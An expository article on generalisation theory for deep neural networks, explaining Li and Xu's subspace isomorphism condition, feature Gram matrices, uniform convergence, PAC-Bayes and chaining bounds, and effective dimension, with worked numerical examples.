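# Subspace isomorphism of learned features across data samples, and its use in generalisation theory

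## Samples, feature matrices and the generalisation gap

A neural network trained on a finite set of examples usually does somewhat worse on new ones, and generalisation theory tries to bound how much worse. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) introduced subspace isomorphism, a condition that compares the internal features a trained network computes on its training examples with those it would compute on the whole distribution behind them. The condition consists of two inequalities between matrices. If they hold, a bound on the network's performance on new data can depend only on the trained weights and the training examples.

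### A fully connected network

A fully connected network turns an input into an output through a chain of layers. The input x is a list of d₀ numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel). Layer l has dₗ neurons, a number known as its width. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the numbers arriving from the layer below and applies a fixed nonlinear function σₗ, the activation. With the weights of layer l in a matrix Wₗ of dₗ rows and dₗ₋₁ columns, the whole computation is

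f₀(W, x) = x,  fₗ(W, x) = σₗ(Wₗ fₗ₋₁(W, x)) for l = 1, …, L.

W without a subscript stands for all the weight matrices together. The last layer gives the network's output, and the vectors fₗ(W, x) from the layers before it are the network's features. Li and Xu leave out the constant "bias" terms that practical networks often add to each sum. They also assume that no activation function increases the distance between two points. This holds for ReLU, the most common activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

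For example, a ReLU layer with two inputs and two neurons could have weights (1, 1) for the first neuron and (1, −1) for the second. The input (0.5, 1.5) then gives the sums 2 and −1, so its feature vector is (2, 0).

### Training loss and population loss

The training sample S consists of n examples, each an input with its correct label, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. That distribution is the population. A loss function scores each prediction, here always between 0 and 1; the simplest one gives 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The training loss of W is its average loss on S, and the population loss is its expected loss on a fresh draw from the population. The generalisation gap is the difference:

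gap(W) = population loss of W − training loss of W.

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) rearranges this definition to show that population loss equals training loss plus the gap, an identity it calls tautological yet important. Modern training drives the training loss close to zero, so the gap makes up nearly all of the population loss. In Li and Xu's experiments, training error hardly distinguished the networks, but their gaps varied. For fully connected networks of seven widths trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the training error never exceeded 0.02%, while the gap, estimated on held-out test images, ranged from 1.6 to 2.15 percentage points. For six ResNets (a deeper, convolutional design) trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, training errors were at most 0.16% and gaps lay between 5.8 and 7.5 points.

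Why is the training loss such a poor guide? It would be a good one if somebody fixed the weights before seeing any data. The training loss would then be an average of n independent draws whose mean is the population loss, and so an unbiased estimate of it, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states for every fixed predictor. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, adds that with probability at least 1 − δ

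gap(W) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, that is about 1.2 percentage points, however many weights the network has.

The argument fails after training, because training uses S to choose W. *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* (2016) states that the loss on S is then a biased estimate of the population loss. If the procedure finds the network with the smallest training loss in some class, that training loss is, on average over samples, no higher than the chosen network's population loss. To see this, let W* be the network in the class with the smallest population loss. The chosen network's training loss is at most that of W*. Since W* does not depend on the data, its training loss averages to its population loss, which is at most the population loss of the chosen network.

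The size of the generalisation gap depends on the data as well as on the network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, it classified 100% of the training images and 52.39% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architecture again. Training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy fell to 10.48%, about what guessing achieves. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore grew from about 48 percentage points to about 90, with no change in training accuracy.

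*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) summarises the finding in a small table, where test error is low for original labels and high for random ones. The summary is fair for the convolutional network in the same experiments, which classified about 86% of test images correctly without regularisation. But it understates the test error of the fully connected network, which already had a large generalisation gap on the original labels.

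### Uniform convergence and the ghost sample

The classical remedy is to bound the gap for every network in the class at once, so that it no longer matters which one training picks. A result of this kind is a uniform convergence bound. For a finite class of M networks it takes one extra line. By Hoeffding's inequality, each network has probability at most exp(−2nt²) of showing a gap above t. The chance that at least one of them does is no larger than the sum of these probabilities, M·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M networks together,

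gap(W) ≤ √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, increasing the number of candidates, M, from one to a million raises the bound only from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points, because the bound depends on the logarithm of M. But M is far larger for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues' network has 1,735,178 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, ln M is about 38 million, and with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images the formula gives a bound near 20 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

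Such a number does not show that the gap is large, because uniform convergence gives only an upper bound on it, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) stresses. Researchers disagree about how far bounds of this type can be improved for deep networks. The definition is also demanding, since Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires a generalisation bound to hold for every distribution of the data, easy or hard. Li and Xu's bounds still hold for all networks simultaneously, but the right-hand side varies with the network. These bounds have the general form C·√((d(f) + ln(1/δ))/n), where C is a constant and d(f) measures the complexity of the trained predictor f. The finite-class bound has ln M in place of d(f), which is the same for every predictor.

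When the weights are real numbers, the class is infinite, so adding up probabilities fails. Proofs then use a ghost sample S′, a hypothetical second set of n examples that is independent of S, comes from the same population and is used only in the proof. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) lists symmetrisation by a ghost sample as one of the two tricks the classical proofs need, along with the sum over probabilities above.

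It works as follows. Suppose some network has a gap larger than t on S. The ghost sample played no part in choosing that network, so its loss on S′ is an honest average and, if nt² is at least 2, lies within t/2 of the population loss with probability at least one half. Whenever that happens, the losses on S′ and on S differ by more than t/2. A large gap to the population therefore tends to show up as a large difference between two finite samples. On the 2n inputs of S and S′ together, a two-class classifier can produce at most 2²ⁿ different patterns of answers, so there is again something finite to count. (That crude count is still too large to give a useful bound; classical theory goes on to show that restricted classes produce far fewer patterns.)

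### The feature matrix and its two products

Li and Xu measure complexity through the features. For a given layer, they put the feature vectors of all n training inputs side by side to form the feature matrix F, with one row per neuron and one column per example. For a layer of 512 neurons and a training set of 50,000 images, F has 512 rows and 50,000 columns. F doesn't include the labels, which affect it only through the trained weights.

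Multiplying F by its transpose gives the feature Gram matrix FFᵀ, which is neurons by neurons, here 512 by 512. The entry for neurons i and k is the sum, over all examples, of the activation of i times the activation of k. More useful is what the matrix measures along a direction. For any list v of 512 numbers whose squares add up to 1,

vᵀFFᵀv = the sum over examples of (v · feature vector)²,

where the dot denotes the ordinary inner product. So vᵀFFᵀv is the total squared length of the features along v. It is large if the examples spread far out in that direction and zero if none of them has any component there.

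The opposite product, FᵀF, has one row and one column per example, so here it is 50,000 by 50,000. Each entry is the inner product of two examples' feature vectors. Many authors call this matrix the "Gram matrix" or "kernel matrix". *Patterns, predictions, and actions* puts examples in rows, so its kernel matrix XXᵀ corresponds to FᵀF here, although it looks like FFᵀ.

The two products share their nonzero eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. If FFᵀv = λv with λ above zero, multiplying both sides by Fᵀ gives FᵀF(Fᵀv) = λ(Fᵀv), so Fᵀv is an eigenvector of FᵀF with the same λ. (Fᵀv cannot be zero, because its squared length is λ times that of v.) The same step works in reverse. A 50,000-by-50,000 kernel matrix from this layer therefore has at most 512 nonzero eigenvalues, and the small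 matrix FFᵀ has all of them. The two products have different eigenvectors, however, and subspace isomorphism concerns those of FFᵀ, which are directions in the space of neurons.

### A two-neuron example

In this example, the layer again has weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the training sample contains the inputs (1.5, 0.5), (1.5, −0.5) and (2, 0). Their feature vectors are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), so the feature Gram matrix B has rows (9, 8) and (8, 9).

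B sends (1, 1) to (17, 17) and (1, −1) to itself, so these are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 17 and 1. On this sample the two neurons mostly rise and fall together, and the features have only a small component along (1, −1), the direction in which the neurons differ. The kernel matrix of the same three examples is 3 by 3, with eigenvalues 17, 1 and 0.

The eigenvectors that belong to one eigenvalue, together with the zero vector, form its eigenspace. In the example, each eigenspace is a line. Feature Gram matrices are symmetric, so their eigenspaces for different eigenvalues are perpendicular. They also have no negative eigenvalues.

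An orthogonal projector is a matrix that sends each vector to the nearest point in a chosen subspace. The projector P onto the line through (1, 1) replaces both coordinates with their average, so it sends (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5). The complementary projector Q = I − P, where I is the identity matrix, gives the remainder, (0.5, −0.5). Placing a projector on both sides of the Gram matrix B restricts B to a subspace. PBP has eigenvalue 17 along (1, 1), QBQ has eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1), and each sends the other direction to zero.

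With the same weights, a ghost sample of (0.5, 1.5), (0.5, −1.5) and (1, 0) has features (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Their Gram matrix A has rows (5, 1) and (1, 5). Every entry of A is smaller than the matching entry of B, but the ghost features are not smaller in every direction. A and B happen to have the same eigenvectors, and A's eigenvalues are 6 along (1, 1) and 4 along (1, −1). Along (1, −1), the ghost features have four times the squared length of the training features.

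For features, the relevant comparison is direction by direction. For symmetric matrices, A ≤ B means that vᵀAv ≤ vᵀBv for every vector v. Unlike two numbers, two matrices often cannot be ordered this way. In the example, neither A ≤ B nor B ≤ A holds, because A is smaller in one direction and larger in the other. One way to recover an inequality is to allow a constant factor. Here A ≤ 4B, because 6 is below 68 and 4 equals 4. Another is to compare the matrices only where the training features are strong, which gives PAP ≤ PBP without a constant factor, because 6 is below 17.

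### What the training sample leaves out

The population counterpart of FFᵀ is nΣ, where Σ is the average of f fᵀ over the population and f is the feature vector of a random input. The factor n puts it on the same scale as FFᵀ from n examples. For weights fixed in advance, FFᵀ is an unbiased estimate of nΣ, just as the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. Neither estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased for trained weights, because they depend on S. FFᵀ on S may then overstate or understate nΣ. In an extreme case, a neuron could stay at zero on every training input but respond strongly to others, so that it would add nothing to FFᵀ and a good deal to nΣ.

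A ghost sample, which exists only in proofs, is independent of S and hence of the trained weights, so the expected value of its feature Gram matrix is exactly nΣ.

The generalisation gap depends on how the network behaves on the population, so Li and Xu's analysis involves nΣ as well as FFᵀ. But only FFᵀ can be computed from the training sample. They assume subspace isomorphism so that they can use FFᵀ in place of nΣ.

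## Three meanings of "equivalent features"

The claim that features are equivalent across samples can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Subspace isomorphism involves a single network, so the same weights W appear on both sides of every inequality. Li and Xu define one version for the population and one for a ghost sample. Directions in the space of neurons span the active subspace if their eigenvalues on the training sample reach a threshold, called the finite resolution. The population features may be larger than the training features by at most a constant factor within this subspace, and must be small outside it.

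Linear equivalence is a relation between the features of two networks, one trained on sample S₁ and the other on sample S₂. Given the same inputs, such as a set of test images, the networks produce feature matrices F₁ and F₂, where column j of each matrix corresponds to the same input. The features are linearly equivalent if F₂ = TF₁ for some invertible matrix T. Real networks satisfy this only approximately, and researchers use similarity scores to measure how closely.

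Spectral equivalence also involves two networks, but no common inputs. It compares the eigenvalues of their feature Gram matrices, each computed from that network's own training sample. The eigenvalues matter because Li and Xu's complexity measure depends on a layer's features only through them. Two networks of the same shape therefore have the same complexity if the eigenvalues in every layer, the size of their weights and the sensitivity of their later layers all match, though their features may respond to quite different things.

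Li and Xu's condition, "subspace isomorphism across samples", involves only one training run, so training one network on each half of a dataset and comparing the two does not test it. The phrase is easily misread as linear equivalence, which would mean that training twice on different data led to the same features.

### Isomorphism in linear algebra

In linear algebra, two subspaces are isomorphic if an invertible linear map takes one onto the other. Finite-dimensional subspaces are isomorphic exactly when they have the same dimension. If u₁, …, uₖ is a basis of one and v₁, …, vₖ is a basis of the other, the linear map that sends each uᵢ to vᵢ is invertible. Two planes in a space of 512 neurons are therefore isomorphic even if they are perpendicular.

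Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, applies the word in this sense to two networks. Subspace match compares groups of neurons using each neuron's activations over all inputs, which form a row of the feature matrix. Two groups match exactly if their rows span the same subspace. Earlier work had found little match between the hidden layers of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Johnson argues that a low match may mean little, giving the example of two small ReLU networks with the same outputs and no match in the hidden layer. Each hidden layer spans a line, so the spans are isomorphic, which Johnson says "suggests that we should be considering these representations as identical".

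The printed weights contain a mistake, since the input (1, 1) gives the output (0, 0) in one network and (1, 1) in the other. The example works if the first weight matrix is the identity in the first network and minus the identity in the second, and each output neuron subtracts the second hidden neuron from the first. Both networks then output zeros on the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Over these two inputs, both hidden neurons have the activations (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second.

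The two spans are different lines, but they are isomorphic because both are one-dimensional. However, the isomorphism pairs a response to one input with a response to the other input. No linear map on the neurons turns one network's features into the other's, because it would have to send the zero vector to (1, 1). The example shows that identical outputs don't require equivalent features, but it gives no reason to treat these features as identical.

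A useful notion of equivalence must restrict the maps or the constants. Linear equivalence restricts the maps by requiring T to act on neurons and be the same for every input. Subspace isomorphism compares two matrices in the same neuron coordinates, without any map, and limits how much larger one may be than the other.

### Rotating a linear network

Comparing the features of two networks requires a map between them because neuron coordinates are partly arbitrary. The clearest case is a network with two layers of weights and no activation function, whose output is W₂W₁x. For any rotation R, replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ leaves the output the same for every input, since RᵀR is the identity, but rotates the features from F to RF.

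The earlier two-neuron layer, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), can serve as W₁. Its sums were positive on all three training inputs, so removing the ReLU doesn't change the features on those inputs. Their Gram matrix still has eigenvalues 17 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). A quarter turn sends the features (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) to (−1, 2), (−2, 1) and (−2, 2). The new Gram matrix, with rows (9, −8) and (−8, 9), has the same eigenvalues, but the eigenvalue 17 now lies along (1, −1). At a resolution of 5, each network's active subspace is a line, and the two lines are perpendicular although the networks compute the same function.

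The rotation affects none of the three comparisons. The features are linearly equivalent with T = R, and the eigenvalues are unchanged. Subspace isomorphism holds for the rotated network with the same constants, because the population matrix rotates with the training matrix. However, directly measuring the overlap between the two networks' active subspaces would be misleading, because the overlap here would be zero.

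ReLU networks have less freedom because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs usually changes the function. But reordering the neurons does not change it, and nothing makes two separate training runs put the same feature on the same neuron.

### Examples where one comparison fails

Even two of these properties together do not guarantee the third.

Spectral equivalence can fail while the other two hold. In the linear network above, let T shrink vectors along (1, 1) by a factor of √17 and leave those along (1, −1) unchanged, and let the next layer undo T. The function stays the same and the features are linearly equivalent, but both eigenvalues are now 1. Suppose the resolution is below 1, so every direction is active in both networks. If the original network satisfies nΣ ≤ κFFᵀ for some constant κ, then multiplying by T on the left and Tᵀ on the right gives the corresponding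 inequality for the new network, with the same κ.

Linear equivalence can fail when the data contain two redundant cues. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let each input consist of a shape cue u = ys and a colour cue v = yt. The strengths s and t are independent, and each is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The sign of either cue gives the label. Suppose that training on one sample produces a network whose only feature is u, and training on another produces one whose only feature is v. Both networks classify every input correctly.

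The mean square of each cue over the population is 2.5. If each sample has four examples in which the cue used has strengths 1, 1, 2 and 2, then each Gram matrix is the single number 10, equal to the population value, 4 × 2.5. Subspace isomorphism therefore holds for both networks with a constant of 1, and the spectra are equal. For any other sample, a constant of 2.5 is enough because no strength is below 1. But T would have to be a single number. On the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), one network has the features 1 and 2 and the other has 2 and 1, so T would have to equal both 2 and 1/2.

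These two features are still similar, with a cosine of 0.9 over the population, because both carry the label. Equal spectra don't guarantee any similarity. For example, if each input contained two independent coin flips, coded as 1 and −1, one network could copy the first flip and another the second. Both networks would have eigenvalue n on every sample of n examples, but their features would be uncorrelated.

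Subspace isomorphism can fail for two networks with identical weights. For example, both might have one neuron whose activation is always 1 and another whose activation is 0 except on a rare kind of input, which has probability 1/n and gives activation M. A sample of n examples contains no such input with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 37% for large n, and two independent samples both miss it about 14% of the time. When both miss it, both Gram matrices have eigenvalues n and 0, so their spectra are equal. The features are also linearly equivalent on every input, since the networks are the same. But the population matrix nΣ has n · (1/n) · M² = M² along the second neuron, compared with 0 in each training sample. If M² is far above the resolution, the condition fails for both networks, even though comparing them with each other would show perfect agreement.

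All three properties can also hold for useless features. Suppose a layer gives the same nonzero vector c for every input. Then FFᵀ and nΣ both equal n·ccᵀ, so subspace isomorphism holds with a constant of 1, and the features have no component outside the active subspace. Two such networks are linearly equivalent, because some invertible matrix maps one constant vector to the other, and their spectra are equal if the vectors have the same length. Later layers then produce the same output for every input. With ten equally common classes, the population error is 90%, the same as random guessing. The training error is close to 90%, so the generalisation gap is small, as expected for such a simple predictor.

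### Isomorphism in empirical process theory

The meaning of "isomorphism" closest to Li and Xu's comes from empirical process theory, which studies how far sample averages can stray from expectations for many functions at once. Bartlett, Mendelson and Philips (2004), in *Local Complexities for Empirical Risk Minimization*, introduced "isomorphic coordinate projections". A coordinate projection takes a function f to the list of its values on the sample, f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ). Bartlett and Mendelson (2005), in *Empirical minimization*, call it an ε-isomorphism on a class of functions if every f in the class satisfies

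(1 − ε)·E f ≤ sample average of f ≤ (1 + ε)·E f,

where E f is the expectation of f over the population. They explain the name by taking each f to be the absolute difference between two other functions, |g₁ − g₂|. The condition then means that the sample preserves the distances between the g's up to factors of 1 − ε and 1 + ε. As in Li and Xu's condition, the functions stay the same and only the data change.

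Uniform convergence, by contrast, bounds the difference between the two averages by the same number λ for every function. Bartlett and Mendelson show that λ generally cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, even for very small classes. A multiplicative comparison can do better, because the error it allows shrinks along with E f. For a class of functions with values 0 and 1 and VC dimension d (a standard measure of the richness of a class), λ is of order √(d/n), while the multiplicative comparison works for expectations down to order (d/n)·ln(n/(ed)), where e is about 2.718. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, these two quantities are about 0.03 and 0.006, ignoring constants.

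The comparison usually fails below some such level. Mendelson (2012), in *Oracle inequalities and the isomorphic method*, therefore works with two cases, in which a function has either a small expectation or a sample mean equivalent to its true mean. Li and Xu's condition has the same form. For a direction v, the relevant function is the squared component of the features along v, whose sum over the sample is vᵀFFᵀv. Mendelson sorts functions by their expectation over the population, whereas Li and Xu sort directions by their eigenvalues on the training sample, which they can compute.

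Li and Xu also need only one side of the comparison. On the active subspace they require vᵀ(nΣ)v ≤ κ·vᵀFFᵀv, which bounds the sample quantity vᵀFFᵀv from below. *Learning without Concentration* (Mendelson, 2014) shows that such a bound can hold when two-sided agreement fails, using a variable Z whose absolute value is 2√n with probability 1/n² and 1 otherwise. For n = 100, the mean of Z² is about 1.04. In roughly 1% of samples, at least one draw has absolute value 20, which raises the sample average of Z² to about 5 or more, so an upper bound near the true mean fails. The lower bound still holds, because large values only raise the sample average, which is never below 1.

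In *Extending the small-ball method*, Mendelson (2017) uses "isomorphic" for one-sided bounds of this kind even when the constant is far from 1, and "almost isometric" when it is close to 1. Li and Xu's usage fits the looser term, "isomorphic", because they allow any fixed κ ≥ 1. They cite both of these Mendelson papers as possible tools for proving their condition.

Learning does not require such an isomorphism. Bartlett and Mendelson construct a class of functions, each representing the extra loss of a predictor compared with the best one available. For every sample, some function in the class has expectation 1/4 and sample average 0, so no sample is isomorphic to the population. The class also contains functions with expectation 1/n that equal −1 on the whole sample. Choosing the function with the smallest sample average selects one of these, and with high probability its expectation is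 at most 1/n.

The sample alone may not reveal such good luck. Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, describe two classes that look identical on every finite sample. The chosen function's expectation is typically of order 1/n in one class but does not shrink with n in the other.

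## A generalisation bound built on the spectrum of learned features

The finite-class bound charges every predictor the same amount, ln M. A small change to its proof gives each predictor a complexity of its own. Choose a probability distribution π over the M predictors before drawing the sample, and allow predictor f a failure probability of δ·π(f) instead of δ/M. These probabilities still add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor satisfies

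gap(f) ≤ √( (ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The distribution π is called the prior, and predictors with a high prior probability get a better bound. But with real-valued weights, a typical prior gives each network probability zero, and ln(1/0) is infinite. Li and Xu therefore use the prior probability of a neighbourhood of f.

### Pointwise dimension

Let B(f, ε) be the set of predictors within distance ε of f. The pointwise dimension of f at scale ε is

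ln( 1 / π(B(f, ε)) ).

For example, suppose the prior draws each of p weights independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and all of f's weights are zero. If the distance between two predictors is the largest difference in any weight, each weight falls within ε of zero with probability ε, so the pointwise dimension is p·ln(1/ε). If only r of the weights affect the loss, the distance can be measured over those r weights alone, and the dimension falls to r·ln(1/ε), however large p is. With a million weights, r = 100 and ε = 0.1, the dimension is about 230 instead of 2.3 million.

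The term comes from fractal geometry, where the dimension is a limit as ε goes to zero. Li and Xu keep ε finite, because a direction in weight space that matters at very fine precision may not matter at a coarser one.

Using a neighbourhood has a cost, since f may have a larger gap than its neighbours. Li and Xu's one-shot bound (their Theorem 1) adds this cost to the complexity term. With the constants from its proof, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all f at once,

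gap(f) ≤ (5/4) · min over ε of { ε + √( (ln(1/π(B(f, ε))) + ln(m/δ)) / 2n ) },

where m is log₂(4√n), rounded up, plus 1.

The proof uses a PAC-Bayes inequality, which bounds the average gap of predictors drawn at random from a distribution μ. Unlike the prior π, μ may depend on the data. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of μ from π, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. Li and Xu take μ to be the prior restricted to the ball B(f, ε) and rescaled so that its total probability is 1. Its density relative to the prior is then 1/π(B(f, ε)) throughout the ball, so the divergence equals the pointwise dimension. If the distance between two predictors is the absolute difference between their gaps, f's gap exceeds the average over the ball by at most ε, so the inequality also bounds f's gap.

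Suppose that f has pointwise dimension 100·ln(1/ε), with n = 10,000 and δ = 5%. The right-hand side is about 0.26 at ε = 0.1 and about 0.23 at ε = 0.001. Its minimum is 0.20, near ε = 0.018. A larger ε makes the bound less precise, while a smaller ε increases the dimension to capture detail that hardly affects the loss.

The distance in this theorem depends on population losses, which are unknown. For networks, Li and Xu use a larger distance that is easier to analyse. It is the square root of the sum of two mean squared differences between the predictors' losses, one over the training sample and one over the population. This distance therefore still depends on the unknown population losses.

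### Adding up all scales

The one-shot bound commits to a single ε. A technique called chaining does better by approximating f with a coarse neighbour, then a finer one, and so on. Two predictors whose losses differ by about ε have gaps that typically differ by only about ε/√n. The high dimension of a fine scale therefore multiplies a small number. Summing over scales gives Li and Xu's Theorem 2, in which C is a constant that does not depend on the problem:

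gap(f) ≤ C · ( min over α of { α + (1/√n) ∫ from α to √2 of √(ln(1/π(B(f, ε)))) dε } + √( ln(2 ln(2n)/δ) / n ) ).

Again, the inequality holds for all f at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The cutoff α is the smallest scale to which the proof refines.

The multiscale bound can be much smaller than the one-shot bound. Suppose the pointwise dimension is 1/ε² and n = 10,000. Without constants and confidence terms, the one-shot bound is ε + 0.01/ε, which is never below 0.2. The multiscale bound is α + 0.01·ln(√2/α), which is about 0.06 at α = 0.01.

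The proof uses a ghost sample S′. Li and Xu bound the difference between the losses on S′ and S using a distance that combines the two samples. They then average over S′ while holding S fixed, which replaces the ghost sample's part of the squared distance with its population value.

### Tight for the worst predictor only

Theorem 3 concerns how much these bounds overstate the gap. The complexity term of f is the minimum over ε in the one-shot bound, without constants and confidence terms. Li and Xu show that for every sample and every prior, the largest absolute gap in the class is at least half the largest complexity term.

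The proof takes ε large enough that B(f, ε) contains the whole class. The ball then has prior probability 1 and dimension 0, so the complexity term is at most ε. The largest difference between two gaps is large enough for ε, and it is at most twice the largest absolute gap.

This lower bound concerns the worst predictor in a class, and no such bound can hold for each predictor separately. A counterexample has a fair coin as the population and four predictors: one with loss 1 on heads only, one with loss 1 on tails only, one with loss 1 on both and one with loss 0 on both. The last predictor has a gap of zero, but its complexity term is 0.05 if 55 of 100 training flips are heads and the prior is uniform.

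The multiscale bound, on which the network results depend, has a weaker guarantee. Li and Xu construct some classes for which it matches the expected largest gap up to constants, and others for which it does not. In one class where it does not, predictors differ only on an event of small probability p, which is split among at least 8n equally rare outcomes. The largest gap then averages at most 2p, while the complexity term is at least √p/2. For p = 0.0001, the gap averages at most 0.0002 and the complexity term is at least 0.005. The discrepancy comes from the mixed distance, because two losses that differ by 1 on an event of probability p have a mean squared difference of p, and so a distance of order √p.

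The theory allows a trained network to have a small generalisation gap and a large complexity. Theorem 3 therefore does not establish, for any individual network, the claim in Li and Xu's abstract that the generalisation of deep networks is "sharply explained" by their complexity measure.

### Where the feature Gram matrices come from

To apply Theorem 2 to a network with weights W, one must know which other weights W′ produce nearly the same outputs. Two layers are enough to show the method. Let the columns of X be the training inputs, and write F₁ = σ₁(W₁X) and F₂ = σ₂(W₂F₁), with F₁′ and F₂′ for the corresponding matrices under W′. Then

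F₂′ − F₂ = [σ₂(W₂′F₁′) − σ₂(W₂′F₁)] + [σ₂(W₂′F₁) − σ₂(W₂F₁)].

The matrix σ₂(W₂′F₁) belongs to a hybrid network with the old first layer and the new second layer. It is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the identity is exact. Li and Xu call such an identity a telescoping decomposition.

Each bracket changes the weights of one layer. Write ‖A‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A, known as the Frobenius norm. Where only W₂ changes, the features F₁ stay fixed, and σ₂ cannot increase distances, so the bracket's norm is at most ‖(W₂′ − W₂)F₁‖. Where only W₁ changes, the features move by at most ‖(W₁′ − W₁)X‖, and the second layer may then amplify that movement. Let M₁ be an upper limit on the amplification for all W′ in the neighbourhood, which Li and Xu call a local Lipschitz constant. Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b²,

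‖F₂′ − F₂‖² ≤ 2M₁²·‖(W₁′ − W₁)X‖² + 2·‖(W₂′ − W₂)F₁‖².

For L layers, the same steps give Lemma 1:

‖F_L′ − F_L‖² ≤ Σₗ L·Mₗ²·‖(Wₗ′ − Wₗ)Fₗ₋₁‖²,

where Mₗ limits the amplification by all layers above l, and M_L = 1 because no layers remain.

The feature Gram matrix comes from expanding the last factor. If δᵢ is the change in the incoming weights of neuron i in layer l, then

‖(Wₗ′ − Wₗ)Fₗ₋₁‖² = Σᵢ δᵢᵀ(Fₗ₋₁Fₗ₋₁ᵀ)δᵢ.

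A weight change therefore matters to the extent that it points along directions in which the incoming features are strong. The earlier two-neuron layer had eigenvalues 17 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). If the weights of a neuron in the next layer move a distance of 0.1 along (1, 1), the squared changes in its incoming sums add up to 0.17 over the three training examples. For the same move along (1, −1), they add up to 0.01.

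The telescoping decomposition is exact, and no step replaces the network with a linear approximation. For example, if the scalar weight w₁ goes from 3 to 4 and w₂ from 2 to 5, the product w₂w₁ rises from 6 to 20, an increase of 14. A first-order Taylor approximation gives 2·1 + 3·3 = 11, because it leaves out the product of the two changes. The telescoping decomposition gives 5·1 + 3·3 = 14, because it multiplies the change in w₁ by the new w₂. The drawback is that the formula contains the new upper layers, so the constants Mₗ must hold for every W′ in the neighbourhood and not only at the trained weights.

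### Effective rank and effective dimension

By Lemma 1, W′ is close to W if a certain quadratic form in W′ − W is small. The pointwise dimension then becomes a question about volumes. Let G be the matrix of the quadratic form, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let R be an upper limit on the norm of the weights. The weights w′ with

(w′ − w)ᵀG(w′ − w) ≤ nε²

fill an ellipsoid around w, whose half-axis along the kth eigenvector is √(nε²/λₖ). (The factor n appears because the norms above are sums over examples, while the distance between predictors uses averages.)

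Along an eigenvector with a small λₖ, the ellipsoid is longer than the whole range of allowed weights. Position in that direction has almost no effect on the output, and a prior can set it to zero. Li and Xu count the remaining directions in the effective rank,

r_eff = the number of eigenvalues with λₖR² ≥ nε²/2.

Within the span of these r_eff eigenvectors, the ball of radius R has a volume equal to that of the ellipsoid times the product of the factors √(R²λₖ/(nε²)). A uniform prior on the ball gives the ellipsoid a probability equal to the inverse of this product. Taking logarithms, with some room for constants, leads to the effective dimension,

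d_eff = ½ Σ ln( 8R²λₖ / (nε²) ), summed over the r_eff largest eigenvalues.

A direction exactly at the threshold adds ½·ln 4, about 0.69, and stronger directions add more.

As an example, let n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and R = 5. Then nε² = 100, the threshold for λₖ is 2, and each counted direction adds ½·ln(2λₖ). The second spectrum in the table is the first multiplied by 100.

| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Effective dimension | Sum of eigenvalues |
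|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000; 500; 50; 0.5; 0.005 | 3 | 10.4 | about 5,550 |
| 500,000; 50,000; 5,000; 50; 0.5 | 4 | 19.6 | about 555,000 |

The effective dimension less than doubles. Each of the three directions already counted adds another ½·ln 100, about 2.3, and the fourth, now counted, also contributes 2.3. This insensitivity to rescaling is useful because the constants Mₗ, which may be large and hard to estimate, affect the bound only by rescaling the spectrum.

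The logarithmic growth depends on the shape of the spectrum, however. With eigenvalues 5,000, 1, 1, 1 and 1, only the largest counts at first, and the effective dimension is 4.6. Multiplying the eigenvalues by 100 makes all five count and raises the effective dimension to 17.5. If a layer had thousands of weak directions just below the threshold, each would add about 2.6. Li and Xu derive the logarithmic behaviour for matrices of strictly low rank and for eigenvalues that decay exponentially, where the effective dimension grows at most like the square of a logarithm. They call the resulting factors "optimistic" for this reason.

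### Choosing a prior without knowing the features

The volume calculation relied on a prior concentrated on the leading eigenvectors of G. The theorems require a prior chosen before seeing the data, but G depends on the trained weights and hence on S.

Without that requirement, the bounds would be false. One could put all the prior probability on the trained network, which would make its pointwise dimension zero at every scale. For n = 50,000 and δ = 5%, the one-shot bound would then limit the gap to about 0.9 percentage points, but Zhang and colleagues' fully connected network, trained on 50,000 images with random labels, had a gap of about 90 points.

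Li and Xu solve this with a prior that draws the weights in stages. For one layer, it first draws a random rank r, then a random r-dimensional subspace of the feature space, and finally the weights, uniformly from a ball inside that subspace. None of these steps uses the data. Most of these subspaces are useless for a given network, but some lie close to its leading eigenvectors, and it is enough that those have positive probability.

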